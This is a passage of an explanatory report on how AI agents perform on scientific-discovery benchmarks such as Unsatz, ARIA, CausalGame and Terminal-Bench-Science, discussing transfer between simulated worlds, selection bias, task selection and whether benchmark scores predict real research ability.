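The separate score matters because real research has no answer key. In LongChang, the simulated room where agents explore freely, Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in seven runs but never wrote a report that its evidence fully supported. The evaluators could tell those seven answers were correct because they had the key, but a scientist working on an open problem would have seen only a claim with gaps in its support.

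### Do agents carry knowledge from one world to another?

Much of science consists of trying a mechanism from one system in another. The Unsatz experiment with pairs of related worlds tests this ability. Some agents began the second world with the true program for the first, some with the program they had found themselves in the first, and some with nothing.

| What the agent had at the start | Second worlds solved |
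|---|---|
| The true program for the first world | 10 of 36 |
| Its own program, which had solved the first world | 5 of 6 |
| Its own program, which had failed in the first world | 1 of 29 |
| No program | 4 of 35 |

Agents with a correct program, from either source, solved 15 of 42 second worlds, and agents without one solved 5 of 64. Ji and colleagues calculated that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). In control worlds that lacked the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. The benefit therefore seems to come from the shared mechanism and not just from having a working program to copy.

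The score of 5 out of 6 is less impressive than it looks, because the agent had already succeeded once in each of these cases, so the agents may have been stronger or the worlds easier. Agents that started the same six worlds with nothing solved two. The comparison still favors the agents with a program, but six cases are very few.

These agents can build on a correct discovery, but the more important limit is that they seldom had one to carry over. They solved the first world in only 6 of the 35 studies in which they went on to use their own program. As a result, they solved 6 worlds out of 35 when starting from their own work, barely more than the 4 they solved from scratch.

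### From simulated worlds to real research

Both worlds in the transfer experiment come from the same generator and use the same modeling language, while real research is much less uniform. A scientist has to choose a question, decide what to measure and find out whether the equipment works. In ARIA's virtual worlds, the agent receives three to six instruments as software tools, and someone else has already decided that they are enough.

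Rowstron and Chadha say their benchmark tests how agents search for hidden rules under controlled conditions, not how they make discoveries in a real laboratory. Even under those conditions, the results were uneven. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world about causal relationships, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

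Scores can also hide how long an agent's experiments would take in a laboratory. In a second ARIA test, the agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best possible material, and each experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. When agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 produced the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. The extra 124 experiments lowered its score by a few points and used some computing time in the simulator, but they could take months in a laboratory.

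The way real data are collected can also bias them. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and four other universities, describes CausalGame, which is designed around this problem. The agent designs a drone by dividing its armor among seven parts. It tests small batches of drones in a simulated canyon, then commits to a design, and the simulator flies 1,000 copies.

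In one scenario, a working antenna gives off a signal that helps the enemy find the drone, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected so that storms disable it early. An agent that looks only at the returning drones may wrongly decide to protect the antenna, because most of them have broken ones. For example, if 100 drones fly with a working antenna and 40 return, while 100 fly with a broken one and 80 return, two thirds of the returning drones have broken antennas.

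Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 30 models, with an average survival rate of 68.0%. The target was 75%, and the best possible designs reach 78–85%. Agents occasionally did fairly well by luck, even though their reports failed to identify the mechanism. The models with the highest marks for their reports scored well on designing experiments and using data, but even they scored close to zero on causal reasoning.

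When the researchers removed the selection bias from the data, survival in the interactive version of CausalGame rose by 8.7 percentage points, more than the 7 points by which the best model missed the target. Most hidden-law benchmarks return the result of every experiment, so they don't test whether an agent would notice missing results. The CausalGame results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

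Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford, takes its tasks from scientists' own work. The tasks include image reconstruction, sensor calibration, simulation and formal proof, and each has its own tests to check what the agent produces. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed 30.0% of the 70 tasks, averaged over three attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 completed 21.4%.

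The low scores are partly a result of how the tasks were selected. Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and the reviewers who chose the 70 looked for ones that current systems could not already solve easily, so the scores don't mean that agents can do 30% of scientific work. The tasks also test a different part of research from hidden-law benchmarks. The designers want agents to do demanding technical work so that scientists can spend more time forming hypotheses and interpreting results, which are closer to what hidden-law benchmarks test.

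No published study appears to have tested whether agents with higher hidden-law scores produce better research. CausalGame compares its results with those on other benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering. Most correlations were below 0.35, and the highest was 0.48. CausalGame concludes that causal reasoning is a largely separate ability. But nearly all the models had survival rates between 59% and 68%, and correlations tend to be weak when scores are so close together. Even the two versions of CausalGame, one interactive and one with a single prompt, had a correlation of only 0.65.

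Three models have been tested on both a hidden-law benchmark and one based on real research. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the research-based benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 10.5%. But on SciLaws-Parallel, the hidden-law benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average structure score was slightly lower, at 48.1% compared with 50.0%. Kimi K3 scored lower than both on each benchmark. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the models ran with different software on each benchmark.

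Training could also weaken any link between scores and the ability to do science. Wiemann and colleagues note that models pass many more DiscoverPhysics worlds in five attempts than in one, which suggests that reinforcement learning (training on rewarded attempts) could raise their scores. They warn that such gains might not carry over to scientific discovery in general.

GPT-6 Astra came first both in Unsatz and in Lee and colleagues' test on open research problems. This could be because finding hidden laws and doing research draw on the same ability, but a model that is better at most things would also come first in both tests, even if the two had little in common.
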